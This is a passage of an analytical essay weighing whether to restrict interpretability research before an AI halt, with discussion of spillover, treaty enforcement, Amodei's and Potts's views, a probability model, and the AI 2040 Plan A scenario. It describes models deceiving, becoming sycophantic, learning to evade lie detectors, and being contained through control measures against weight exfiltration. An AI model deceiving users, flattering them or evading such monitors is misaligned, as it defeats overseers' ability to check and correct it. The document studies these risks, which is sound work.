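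H3's designers wanted to do without most of this machinery because attention takes a lot of computation. If a model compares every word with every other, a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. A state-space model reads the text in order and keeps updating a running summary, so its computation grows much more slowly, by a factor of about 13 when the text goes from 1,000 words to 10,000. But these models were worse at language and had trouble recalling what came after a particular word, which induction heads do well.

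The designers studied this weakness with a toy task called associative recall. A model reads pairs such as "a 2, b 7, c 4", then sees "b" and has to answer "7". They sketched a two-layer attention model that could solve the task and said Anthropic's work on induction heads had inspired it. Then they built a state-space layer with the same ability. One part keeps the word just read, another stores information across the whole text, and multiplying their signals lets the model match a word with whatever followed it.

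*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the episode, quotes this acknowledgement and a similar one for Hyena, an architecture that builds on H3. Hyena's designers wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" earlier research that included mechanistic studies of transformers. The post's author doubted that either design would become the state of the art or bring dangerous AI much closer, but concluded that the spillover argument was no longer just theoretical. Secrecy would have drawbacks too, and the author was unsure whether publishing interpretability research is worth the risk.

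Some replies were more sceptical. One commenter pointed out that designers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, none of which, as far as the commenter knew, had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. The commenter found this only slightly reassuring. So few new ideas of any kind survive in larger models that each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect. It is also hard to tell from an acknowledgement how much the research contributed. H3's designers may have found the induction-head work essential, or they might have reached the same design a few months later without it.

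In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who works on language models at Stanford, defends the field against the complaint that it does not improve models. He gives a longer list of cases where it has, including H3 and a related design called BASED, and regards them as good news. His earliest case is from 2013, when two researchers used a new method of explaining image classifiers to find one that beat the existing record. More recently, researchers noticed that transformers use certain words as "attention sinks", where they put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Potts says the study of such oddities contributed to several fundamental improvements.

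Potts's example of positional encodings is probably more important than H3, because it concerns the models that people use. A transformer needs a way to represent the order of words. Early designs gave each position its own label. By studying what the models had learned, researchers identified the limits of this method and found others that coped better with long texts, which helped enable current models to read very long documents at once. Potts calls this interpretability "in a broad sense", since he includes informal analysis guided by intuition. Under that definition, spillover is certainly real, but a rule against interpretability research would cover almost any careful study of how a model behaves.

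Potts urges his fellow interpretability researchers to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models and to rely less on AI safety to justify their work. He thinks they have yet to produce a clear success in safety. Although he does not argue for any restriction, an advocate of a halt could quote him as evidence that some leading researchers consider spillover into capabilities a goal.

None of this shows that interpretability helps capabilities more than it helps safety. One commenter on the H3 case study thinks it must, because improving models is easier than aligning them and many more people are working on it, so most uses of a new insight will be to improve models. Another replied that if there are already many ways to improve a model, one more may add very little, whereas a single workable approach to an unsolved problem might be invaluable. Nobody in the exchange had data to settle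 the matter. The first commenter advised studying models' values in particular, instead of their workings in general, so that any use of the results is likely to be for safety.

Interpretability research is less attractive to someone who expects a halt. During a race, alignment researchers are short of time, and a tool that speeds up their work by a year could be decisive. During a halt they might have decades, so saving a year matters less. Meanwhile, any advance in training methods weakens the limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. The transformer did not come out of interpretability research, but another idea of that size would let a developer who stayed within the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP match an older run of about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than DeepSeek used for V3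 or R1.

The same reasoning applies to results published before a halt begins, since nobody can withdraw an idea once others have read it. A laboratory that accepts this could still publish work that has little bearing on capabilities and show the rest to a few trusted colleagues first. But it would be difficult to tell which work is which. If most of the spillover comes from a few important results, a laboratory could publish harmless papers for years and learn almost nothing about whether the next one is harmless.

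### When solving a problem removes a reason to wait

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, offers a reason in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) to avoid some safety research even if it contributes nothing to capabilities. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and governments understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI's deployment while the problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may allow deployment even if it is unsolved. Dai accepts that the difference is one of degree.

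Suppose an AI has one legible problem, which researchers need five years to solve, and one illegible problem, which they need ten years to solve (the numbers are invented). Leaders deploy the AI once the legible problem is solved, five years before the illegible one is. If extra effort solves the legible problem in two years, leaders deploy the AI eight years before the illegible problem is solved. But if somebody makes the illegible problem legible, leaders wait the full ten years, until both are solved.

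This is why Dai thinks that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He prefers making an illegible problem legible to working directly on it, because developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise. He advises researchers on what to work on, but does not ask anyone to stop them from choosing differently.

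Dai's post does not apply the argument to interpretability, and doing so takes some further assumptions. One of the most legible safety problems is that nobody can see what a model is thinking. A minister needs no technical training to be alarmed that a company cannot tell whether its product is lying, and MIRI relies on the same fact in its case for a halt. If researchers built a lie detector for models and it passed every test they could devise, companies could use it to reassure the minister. Yet the detector might fail on models more capable than those it had worked on. It would also leave open what goals a superintelligence should have and who should control it, questions that leaders find easy to overlook.

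An advocate of a halt would lose more than a few years of delay, because public alarm is the main thing that could produce a treaty. A commenter on Dai's post criticises MIRI's own strategy on similar grounds. MIRI has concentrated on the danger that misaligned AI will take over, and the commenter argues that if somebody announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no reason to keep holding AI back, even though other serious problems remained.

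Interpretability could just as easily have the opposite effect. If researchers found a hidden goal in a model that millions of people were using, they would turn an obscure problem into one that any politician could understand, which is the kind of work Dai values most. The argument for restricting interpretability therefore applies mainly to tools that certify models as safe, and much less to tools that expose faults. But researchers often can't know in advance which kind a project will produce, and the same tool may do both.

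The most direct objection to Dai is that leaders do not wait for legible problems to be solved. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later, as one commenter recalled, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If leaders deploy AI regardless, solving a problem they know about does not speed up deployment. Dai replied that the argument can be restated in terms of whichever problems would hold up deployment.

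The restated argument is logically sound but applies to much less. Companies have released many frontier models without being able to interpret any of them, so opacity does not seem to have delayed many deployments so far. If so, a better lie detector would do little to speed companies up. It might still matter to governments considering a treaty, and the argument is more plausible there, but it depends on a guess about what would influence their decision.

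Other replies dispute the claim that effort on legible problems is wasted. Dai wrote the post after feeling uneasy that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter answered that Anthropic would not delay a model just because the document describing its intended behaviour was mediocre, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive at the same time with worse instructions. The same commenter thought that safety work is most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, because by then researchers can demonstrate the problems in experiments, which also makes them legible.

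Dai discusses an objection, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve a legible problem before they can make progress on a less legible one. The objection seems strong in the case of interpretability, since it is hard to see how anyone would learn to read a superintelligence without first learning to read something simpler. Dai responds by asking whether there are less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

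Some readers also complained that the post gave no examples of illegible problems. Dai had left them out because he expected people to dismiss any example as not a real problem, and he later published a list. One critic feared that the argument would draw scarce talent away from urgent problems towards ones that researchers had neglected for good reason. Another reader was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly to it, but thought that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, and gave the example of training models on human ratings. Interpretability might make illegible problems worse if a company trained a model until the lie detector stopped going off, since the model might only have learned to avoid setting it off.

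Keeping interpretability results secret would not prevent false reassurance. A company that trusted a secret lie detector would deploy its model just as early as one that trusted a published detector, and outside critics would be unable to find the secret detector's flaws. Someone who worries mostly about reassurance should therefore want interpretability results published, whereas Soares recommends against publishing the most powerful ones.

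### When inspectors cannot tell the difference

The remaining argument is about enforcement and would apply even if interpretability research were entirely beneficial. A ban on improving algorithms is harder to enforce if very similar work stays legal, because violators can claim their projects are the legal kind and inspectors have to judge what each project is for.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 measures that could help governments check whether others are obeying a ban on AI research. Scher deliberately leaves open which research the ban should cover, and he does not apply his analysis to interpretability. But much of what he says about inspection is relevant to whether a government could safely exempt interpretability research.

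Inspectors would have to watch people as well as count chips, because some algorithmic research needs very few chips. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and the draft agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 undeclared. Inspectors might interview researchers, read their code or station auditors in their offices. They would pay most attention to organisations that have the expertise to do restricted research, or whose permitted work looks like it. An interpretability laboratory would often fit both descriptions, since it employs people who understand models in detail and gives them access to the weights.

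H3 shows how closely interpretability research can resemble architecture design. A researcher who wants to know how attention recalls a word, and a designer who wants to replace attention with something that needs less compute, might both train a two-layer network on associative recall, each using only a few chips. An inspector might find their code nearly identical, and the difference would appear only in how they used the results. Scher suggests that researchers in monitored fields could register their plans in advance, but warns that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult.

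Simple rules are easier to enforce. If governments banned all new training, inspectors would only have to distinguish training from the use of existing models, though Scher thinks most realistic restrictions would be more complicated. Every exemption makes the rules harder to enforce, but that argument applies to any exemption, and MIRI's agreement already exempts applied research such as drug discovery, which a violator could also use as cover. Interpretability research would be better cover because it deals with general-purpose models, but this is only a difference of degree.

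The existing drafts do not settle how much interpretability research would be restricted, and the November 2025 agreement does not mention it in its articles on training or research. Scher and colleagues define "methods used to create frontier models" to exclude techniques, such as prompting, that do not change a trained model's parameters. Most interpretability research would be unrestricted under that definition because it examines a finished model. But Article VIII of the November text refers to methods of training general-purpose AI instead of using the defined phrase, and according to its commentary, the prohibition would have to extend to all research that might increase capabilities, including better algorithms for running models.

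The earlier version of *Article VIII*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is broader than the November text. It uses the phrase about frontier models and restricts any improvement in those methods that would increase capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, while the November text covers only large improvements. The table applies both versions to some typical projects. The classifications are inferences from the wording, and officials at MIRI or elsewhere might disagree with them.

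| Project | November 2025 agreement | Earlier website draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a trained model's internal signals to detect lying | Probably unrestricted | Probably unrestricted |
| Removing parts of a model that turn out to do nothing, so that it runs more cheaply | Probably unrestricted under the article, but doubtful under its commentary | Probably restricted |
| Studying how models acquire an ability during training | Depends on whether the results would bring a large improvement | Depends on whether they would bring any improvement |
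| Training a model whose workings are easier to follow | Unrestricted if it is no more capable or cheaper to develop | Unrestricted if it is no more capable or efficient |
| Using such findings to design a better architecture | Restricted if the improvement is large | Restricted |

The projects in the middle of the table are hard for officials to judge. Anthropic's researchers studied induction heads to learn how models acquire an ability, and when they began, an official would have had little reason to expect H3. Officials who waited to see what came of such research would act too late, but restricting it in advance would also block a good deal of work that never helps anyone build a stronger model.

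The November agreement also restricts training runs above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved techniques. Article VIII would let someone who invented a way to train more transparent models study it, but they could not try it at that scale until officials added it to the list. The list does not apply to smaller runs or to research that involves no training. The Technical Body could also grant an exception for interpretability if the United States and China did not object.

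Officials could also treat interpretability as controlled research and let it continue under monitoring. Scher and colleagues suggest placing American and Chinese auditors inside organisations whose projects are "difficult to distinguish from restricted research". This seems a reasonable answer to the enforcement problem, and much milder than prohibition. Scher's later paper adds that officials might review results before publication. For interpretability, this would resemble the secrecy Soares wants, except that governments rather than researchers would decide what to withhold.

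Monitoring has its own drawbacks. The auditors would have to recognise a capability advance when they saw one, and few people have that skill. Two rival governments would also learn whatever the laboratory discovered.

Still, prohibiting interpretability research might make violations more likely by leaving AI experts with less permitted work. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, which would leave thousands of experts looking for something else to do. After the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments faced a similar problem with its nuclear scientists, and in 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center to give the scientists peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. Scher and colleagues cite the centre as a precedent for AI researchers, and a monitored interpretability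 laboratory would be an obvious place to employ them.

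## Why others would keep interpretability open, and how the answer depends on the odds of a halt

Most people who want interpretability research to stay open expect companies to keep building stronger models whether or not anyone understands how they work. If they are right, restricting the research would reduce our understanding of those models with almost no benefit, because there would be no halt to protect. A few also deny that the research has improved capabilities at all.

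### The record of spillover

In an online debate about whether researchers can separate safety from capabilities, one participant asked for a single example of a substantial advance in the state of the art that research on models' inner workings had decisively influenced. The participant considered it insufficient that such influence was conceivable, and argued that safety had so far been gaining on capabilities, with almost no spillover into capabilities.

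The participant also proposed a way to check for spillover into general ability. Researchers can score a model on general ability and on a safety measure, such as how reliably a method detects trojans (harmful behaviours planted in a model). They then apply their new technique and repeat both scores. If the safety score rises and the general score doesn't change, there is no spillover to worry about.

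That test would detect a technique that immediately makes a model stronger. It would have missed the influence of induction-head research on H3, because that research did not itself raise any model's score. Someone in the same debate cited Hyena, H3's successor, as the obvious counterexample. They added that examples were hardly needed, since interpretability can only be useful if it helps people steer AI systems and build more reliable ones.

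This and the cases Potts lists make "next to none" look too strong. But nobody in the debate named a leading model that owed its lead to detailed study of another model's internals. Hyena was a promising design at the time, and Potts's best example, positional encodings, involved a good deal of informal analysis.

Even the narrower claim would not reassure Soares. He expected the dangerous insights to come only after more progress, so he would have predicted a fairly clean record. The record is stronger evidence against the view that interpretability is already speeding up frontier AI. Some supporters of a slowdown remain torn. One, who was confident that slowing AI is good, guessed in another discussion that generic interpretability work still does more good than harm, but was very uncertain.

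### What the research offers if nobody stops

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei assumes that AI will keep advancing. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he writes, and he thinks interpretability is one of the best ways to steer. Watching what a model does is an unreliable way to detect deceit, and Amodei compares it to finding out whether somebody is a terrorist by asking him.

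Amodei had reason to be encouraged by recent progress. A model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons help represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers call this superposition. Anthropic's researchers and others found that the sparse autoencoder, a technique borrowed from signal processing, could identify combinations of neurons that each represent something a person would recognise, such as hesitation, or music that expresses discontent. They found over 30 million of these "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more.

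Researchers can change the strength of a feature as well as observe it. When Anthropic's staff strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations. They have also traced some of the "circuits" through which features act on one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, and the Texas and "capital" features together activate Austin. By 2025 they had found only a few circuits, by hand, out of what they expected to be millions.

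Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would show, with high probability, whether a model tends to lie or seek power, or is vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that trick it into ignoring its restrictions). He would "bet strongly" on having a reliable one within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

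If those dates are right, the scanner will arrive three to nine years after the models that most need scanning. Amodei wants to narrow the gap with more money and researchers, and with export controls on chips, which he thinks could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China. They could use some of that lead for interpretability. A year or two would cover a three-year gap only if the research also sped up considerably, and it would fall far short of nine years. MIRI's supporters could fairly cite the same dates as an argument for stopping.

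Amodei would answer that the race "is not an all-or-nothing matter". Each advance lets developers diagnose somewhat more, which improves the odds a little even if the full scanner comes late. The research is then more like the islanders' hospital beds than the closing of their ports. Whether this comparison holds depends on the premise that divided people earlier, that a superintelligence with one undetected flaw would kill everyone. If that is true, a scanner that finds most flaws may not prevent the disaster, because a flaw it misses could still be fatal.

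In the essay, Amodei wants developers to keep models from learning to evade a lie detector by treating interpretability as a teacher treats an unseen exam. They should be very hesitant to train production models on its results, and they should not consult it too often, since each change to training based on a scan leaks a little of the exam. The rule is sensible, but a company whose product is late and whose scan shows a fault will be under pressure to train until the fault disappears from the scan.

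*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, makes a national-security case for the research. It starts from a warning by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, that leaders will not adopt AI systems they find unreliable and Congress will not fund them. Better interpretability might let engineers correct outdated facts in a model, make it forget secrets it has memorised, or block jailbreaks. Engineers can already attempt the first two, but this tends to damage the model's other abilities.

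The fellow asks the federal government to make interpretability a strategic priority and fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the results. The fellow also wants federal agencies to work with companies and interpretability researchers to attack AI systems, and then to work on the weaknesses they find. When the government buys AI for high-stakes work, it should prefer systems that people can interpret, which would first require a way to rank systems by interpretability. The fellow grants that the research lags behind capabilities and has sceptics, and that a safety strategy needs other elements.

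The benefit offered here is faster adoption, including by the armed forces, which is close to what Dai's argument would lead an opponent of AI development to fear. The memo presents a choice between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and slowing deployment and falling behind. It does not mention an agreement under which rivals slow down too. Someone who expects such an agreement will see the fellow's promise of "justified confidence" as a threat to it, at least if the confidence proves unjustified. Amodei says openly that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries where customers need explanations.

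### What it has found and missed

This matters only if interpretability tools find real problems, preferably before a model is released. Amodei describes a trial at Anthropic in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" had to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

This was a fair test of whether the tools can contribute to an investigation. It was easier than a real check of a new model, because the blue teams knew there was a flaw to find and a flaw inserted on purpose may be simpler than one that emerges during training. Amodei does not claim that a team without the tools would have failed.

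In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a flaw that nobody had planted. It became extremely sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with its users far too readily. Potts points out that people noticed this from the model's behaviour, worked out the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, studying the model's internals didn't help anyone catch the problem early or fix it. Potts says that if it had, he would have been convinced that interpretability and safety belonged together, but he concludes, "I still don't have a success story to point to here."

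Sycophancy is a borderline safety problem, and it is visible in conversation. Interpretability should be most useful for hidden faults, so its absence from this episode is weaker evidence against it than Potts's disappointment might suggest. However, it is also hardest to establish that a tool has missed nothing when the faults are hidden.

Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large, varied teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, both to strengthen those tests and to have something ready when they begin to fail, as he is sure they will once the stakes and the adversaries grow. He and Amodei largely agree about the long term but differ over how much interpretability tools already do.

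Barez (2026) makes the same complaint in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, writing that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action". His research agenda describes a system that would let a doctor, for example, ask why a model gave certain advice, get an explanation in medical terms, and order a correction without knowing how the model works. The system would form and test a hypothesis about the model's internals, find the components responsible, predict the side effects of editing them, and then edit them.

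Barez wants to evaluate this system on three uses, including predicting during training which abilities a model is about to acquire. That use bears directly on the case for a halt. The method is still a proposal, but if it gave warning partway through a run, it would reduce the uncertainty that MIRI describes and make it more practical to pause just short of the danger. A company might also use it to learn when an ability it wanted was on the way, so the method could be useful to the people MIRI wants to stop.

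### Whether a research ban would slow alignment

Scher and colleagues announced their draft agreement on an internet forum in November 2025. A commenter who favoured a managed slowdown over a halt replied that banning AI research would be a mistake. The commenter agreed that the world might need to stop for decades, but was not certain of it. If alignment can be solved sooner, the commenter argued, the speed of work on it matters a great deal, and a ban on AI research would slow that work badly.

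The commenter accepted that it is frightening for governments to have to separate alignment research from capabilities research. But the commenter still thought it better to work out which experiments are safe, for example by testing whether developers could keep control of a model that was trying to subvert them, and then study the most capable models that pass. Besides time, alignment researchers need computing power, money, talented colleagues, and smarter AIs, both as assistants and as subjects for experiments. The commenter thought MIRI should say more clearly how it weighs extra years against extra years with better models to study.

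Readers closer to MIRI's position replied that the new international body would decide whether to grant most of these things. If safety researchers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, couldn't continue without a large amount of computing, they could petition the body. A panel of independent researchers could confirm the need, and the body could commission a datacentre for them. On this view, the two sides differ mainly about whether such permission should be routine or exceptional.

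The replies also questioned how much would be lost under the ban. They argued that negotiating any agreement would take at least a year, and more likely several. By then, companies would have built models about as capable as anyone could safely study, and researchers could get plenty of help from those models without making them fundamentally smarter. They also argued that an AI that could do alignment research from start to finish would be too dangerous to run at scale.

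Much of the disagreement is about whether AIs somewhat better than today's can do a large share of the work while developers can still control them. If they can, the ban would lose the most productive years of alignment research; otherwise it would lose little. The petition does address the need for computing power, but under the draft agreement such exceptions would depend on the rival governments in Washington and Beijing, so the research could go only as fast as they agreed to let it.

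Interpretability is in a better position than most alignment research because much of it consists of studying finished models, which the draft agreement would probably still allow. The ban would hurt interpretability mostly by denying it newer models and by leaving researchers unsure what they were allowed to do. One of the agreement's authors told another commenter that the team did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII, which restricts research.

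### An illustration with numbers

Whether to restrict interpretability now, before any halt, depends on how likely a halt is. A small model can illustrate this, though nobody has measured any of its numbers.

As before, let *p* be the chance that governments achieve a halt and it holds, but now assuming that interpretability research is restricted. Let *V* be the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe if there is a halt, and *W* the chance if there isn't. Open interpretability work lowers the chance of a halt by *d*, through capability spillover and false reassurance, but raises *W* by *g*, because developers who carry on understand their models better.

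With a restriction, the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is *pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*. With open research it is (*p* − *d*)*V* + (1 − *p* + *d*)(*W* + *g*). Subtracting the second from the first shows that restriction pays when

*d*(*V* − *W* − *g*) > (1 − *p*)*g*.

The left side is the expected loss from open research. With probability *d*, open research prevents a halt that would otherwise have happened, and the loss is then the difference between *V* and the improved *W*. The right side is the expected gain, an improvement of *g* in the worlds where no halt would have happened either way.

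If *V* = 0.9, *W* = 0.5, and *d* and *g* are both 0.02, the left side is 0.02 × 0.38 = 0.0076. The right side is 0.02 × (1 − *p*), which is smaller only if *p* is above 0.62. At a *p* of 80%, restriction gives humanity an 82% chance and open research 81.6%. At 20%, restriction gives 58% and open research 58.8%. Restriction is therefore better at the higher *p* and worse at the lower one, though the differences are small because the research is assumed to have small effects.

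Changing one number at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Restriction pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| *W* is 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 22% |
| *d* is 0.01 instead of 0.02 | 81% |
| *g* is 0.01 instead of 0.02 | 22% |

The row for *W* represents someone closer to MIRI's view, who thinks that humanity has little chance without a halt. For this person, losing a halt is much worse, so restriction is worthwhile at far lower odds. At the other extreme, someone who believes that open interpretability work does nothing to lower the chance of a halt sets *d* to zero. The left side is then zero, and restriction isn't worthwhile at any *p* short of certainty, which is why the record of spillover is worth arguing about.

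A fixed *d* overstates the case for restriction when a halt is unlikely. If *p* is 62%, a *d* of 0.02 means that open research removes about one thirtieth of the chance of a halt. If *p* is only 5%, the same *d* means that it removes two fifths, and it is hard to believe that a few hundred papers would do that. If open research instead always removes one thirtieth of the chance, then at 5% the left side of the inequality is about 0.0006 and the right side is 0.019, so the loss from restriction is roughly thirty times the gain.

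Scher and colleagues concede that political will for a halt is lacking. A reader who infers a low *p* from this, and who finds the original numbers roughly right, should want interpretability kept open. But pessimists about alignment also tend to doubt that interpretability would save a world without a halt, so they would lower *g* as well as *W*. If *W* is 0.1, *g* is 0.005, and open research still reduces the chance of a halt by a thirtieth, restriction is the better choice once *p* passes about 16%. So a pessimist can support restriction even if they think a halt is unlikely, but probably not if they think it is nearly hopeless.

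### What the model leaves out

In the model, interpretability helps only when there is no halt, but it could also be valuable during one. Without tools that show what an AI is aiming at, officials deciding when to resume development would have to judge it by its behaviour, which a deceptive AI could fake. In the forum discussion, a supporter of managed slowdown objected that MIRI's agreement would slow practical safety research. They considered this a major point against the agreement and said it amounted to not having a good exit plan.

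The omission affects which choice is better. If open research also raises *V*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe with a halt, by as little as 0.008, restriction becomes the worse choice at every value of *p* in the original example. That increase is less than half the benefit assumed in the example for a world without a halt.

An advocate of restriction can reasonably reply that it would only postpone the research. If the halt lasts for decades, interpretability researchers can make up a few missing years under supervision, and *V* hardly changes. This reply is weaker if the halt is short, and weaker still if a restriction drives people out of the field before the halt begins.

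In the model, restriction is also all or nothing. Soares suggests that researchers share their most dangerous findings privately and publish the rest, which might avoid much of the spillover and keep most of the benefit. If researchers could recognise those findings in time, this would be better than both options in the example, though it would not prevent false reassurance.

Finally, *d* need not be a harm at all. Amodei is "quite skeptical" that even companies within democracies could slow down to deal with AI's risks, and likens the attempt to stopping a freight train with your toe. But he thinks it would be barely possible if compelling evidence of danger emerged. In 2025 he did not believe such evidence existed, and he thought interpretability was the most likely way to find it. Experiments in which researchers coax a model into lying persuade only some people, but a record of a widely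 used model privately planning to deceive its users would be harder to dismiss.

If discoveries of that kind raised the chance of a halt by more than spillover and reassurance lowered it, *d* would be negative and restriction would never be worthwhile. People at MIRI have more reason than most to expect such discoveries, since they believe that present methods produce misaligned models, and a working tool would reveal the misalignment. The danger for them is a tool that only partly works, misses the misalignment, and leads a government to conclude that there is none.

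## The case for slowing AI under joint control instead of stopping it

Someone who wants years of caution but also better models to study could ask governments to slow AI development together and supervise it closely. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published the fullest plan of this kind, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, superintelligence leads to either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In the new one, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

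The group calls Plan A a recommendation, but wrote it as a year-by-year story. It assumed that the American government would choose well, and tried to portray other governments realistically. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare that many plans for AI "fall apart if you look at them too closely", and he uses a detailed story to examine a plan closely. Many readers found it hard to tell which events the group was recommending and which it was only predicting.

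The plan is mainly meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AIs will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

### What the two governments would agree to

In the story, the two governments make the deal in 2029. Each declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models for about six months while technicians install monitoring equipment. People can keep using existing models. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should instead regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, partly because an intelligence explosion could begin during the negotiations.

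Much as under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would watch the chip factories, which could sell only to licensed customers, and would trace existing chips through sales records. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. Owners would then move these chips to licensed datacentres, where auditors from the other country could monitor how the chips were used. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop.

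MIRI would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, while under Plan A companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would go on training frontier models and selling access to them. They would have to do this in the monitored datacentres and keep their models below a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time. Each government, rather than a global regulator, would regulate its own companies and watch how the other did so.

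*AI 2040 Plan A* proposes a rule for research called "Total Research Transparency". Companies would have to publish how they train frontier models, including the architecture, algorithms and alignment methods, and let outsiders examine the models. They would not publish the weights. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's reasons for this, which are that a secret project could use published weights to start an intelligence explosion, and that anyone could strip out the safeguards and ask the model for help with a bioweapon.

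With this information, outside scientists could look for mistakes in a company's case that its model is safe, and so could its competitors, who would have a motive to find them. Voters could learn what values a company had trained into its AIs. Companies would also have less reason to invest in better algorithms if they had to give them away. The group welcomes this because it would rather see AI improve through more computing power than through new methods. But the effect may be weak. According to a commenter on the group's announcement, co-author Romeo Dean has conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would mostly be up to regulators.

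For interpretability, this rule is close to the opposite of the trusted circle that Soares proposed. Frontier companies would publish their most powerful insights, and regulators would decide whether anyone may use them. A finding like the one that inspired H3 would reach everybody, including any secret project. But the plan also relies on interpretability to help produce honest AIs, so restricting interpretability would damage the plan.

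In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new abilities after its release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators are alarmed because they approve models by testing them before release, and they could no longer predict from those tests what a model might become. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on condition that the United States accepts it too.

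Companies would keep building datacentres under the deal, so if it collapsed, the race would resume at a faster pace than before. The authors therefore want each side to be able to destroy the other's new chips. American companies would build their datacentres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese troops, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. The rival government might also hold a kill switch. If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose the chips they had added since signing it. The authors call this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

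### Raising capabilities in stages

The governments raise the limit on AI capability through the early 2030s, as fast as they think is safe. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AIs match the best human experts but are cheaper and faster. The reason given for stopping there is that people could still safely get useful work out of such AIs even if some were misaligned.

The governments rely on control, AI researchers' term for precautions that should work regardless of the AI's goals. Guards search people leaving the datacentre for storage devices, and its outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor each model and report anything suspicious to a person. Testers keep trying to break the security. Alexander says that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the governments stop before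 building one.

Enormous numbers of these expert-level AIs then work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it in a decade on their own. But he thinks a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. Since nobody would know at first whether the AIs were trustworthy, much of the early research would go into making them so. If that research failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. In the story the research succeeds. Around 2040 governments hand the AIs final control over dangers such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after.

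In the slowdown scenario, the economy still roughly doubles each year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a dividend from the state, so few people living through it would call it a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), thinks these projections are too optimistic, but that the plan would still work with much slower growth.

### Plan S, and a version that dismantles the chip industry

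The scenario also describes other choices a president might make, including racing ahead and sabotaging China's projects. The one nearest to MIRI's position is Plan S, for "Shut It All Down". Under this plan, governments first stop frontier AIs from becoming more capable, because the AIs and the companies that own them grow more powerful every day and nobody knows where this will lead. Development resumes once the world has had several years to plan a safe way forward. According to the scenario, the best versions of Plan S "acknowledge that the deal will eventually end".

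The authors take the idea of a shutdown (Plan S) seriously. They consider it better than slowing AI under joint control (Plan A) if a deal would be stable, and if more capable AIs would do little for safety research or create more danger than they removed. Plan A is better if a deal would be unstable and more capable AIs would be safe and useful early on. The authors are unsure, but they lean towards Plan A because they think even a well-run shutdown might collapse within about a decade and start another race.

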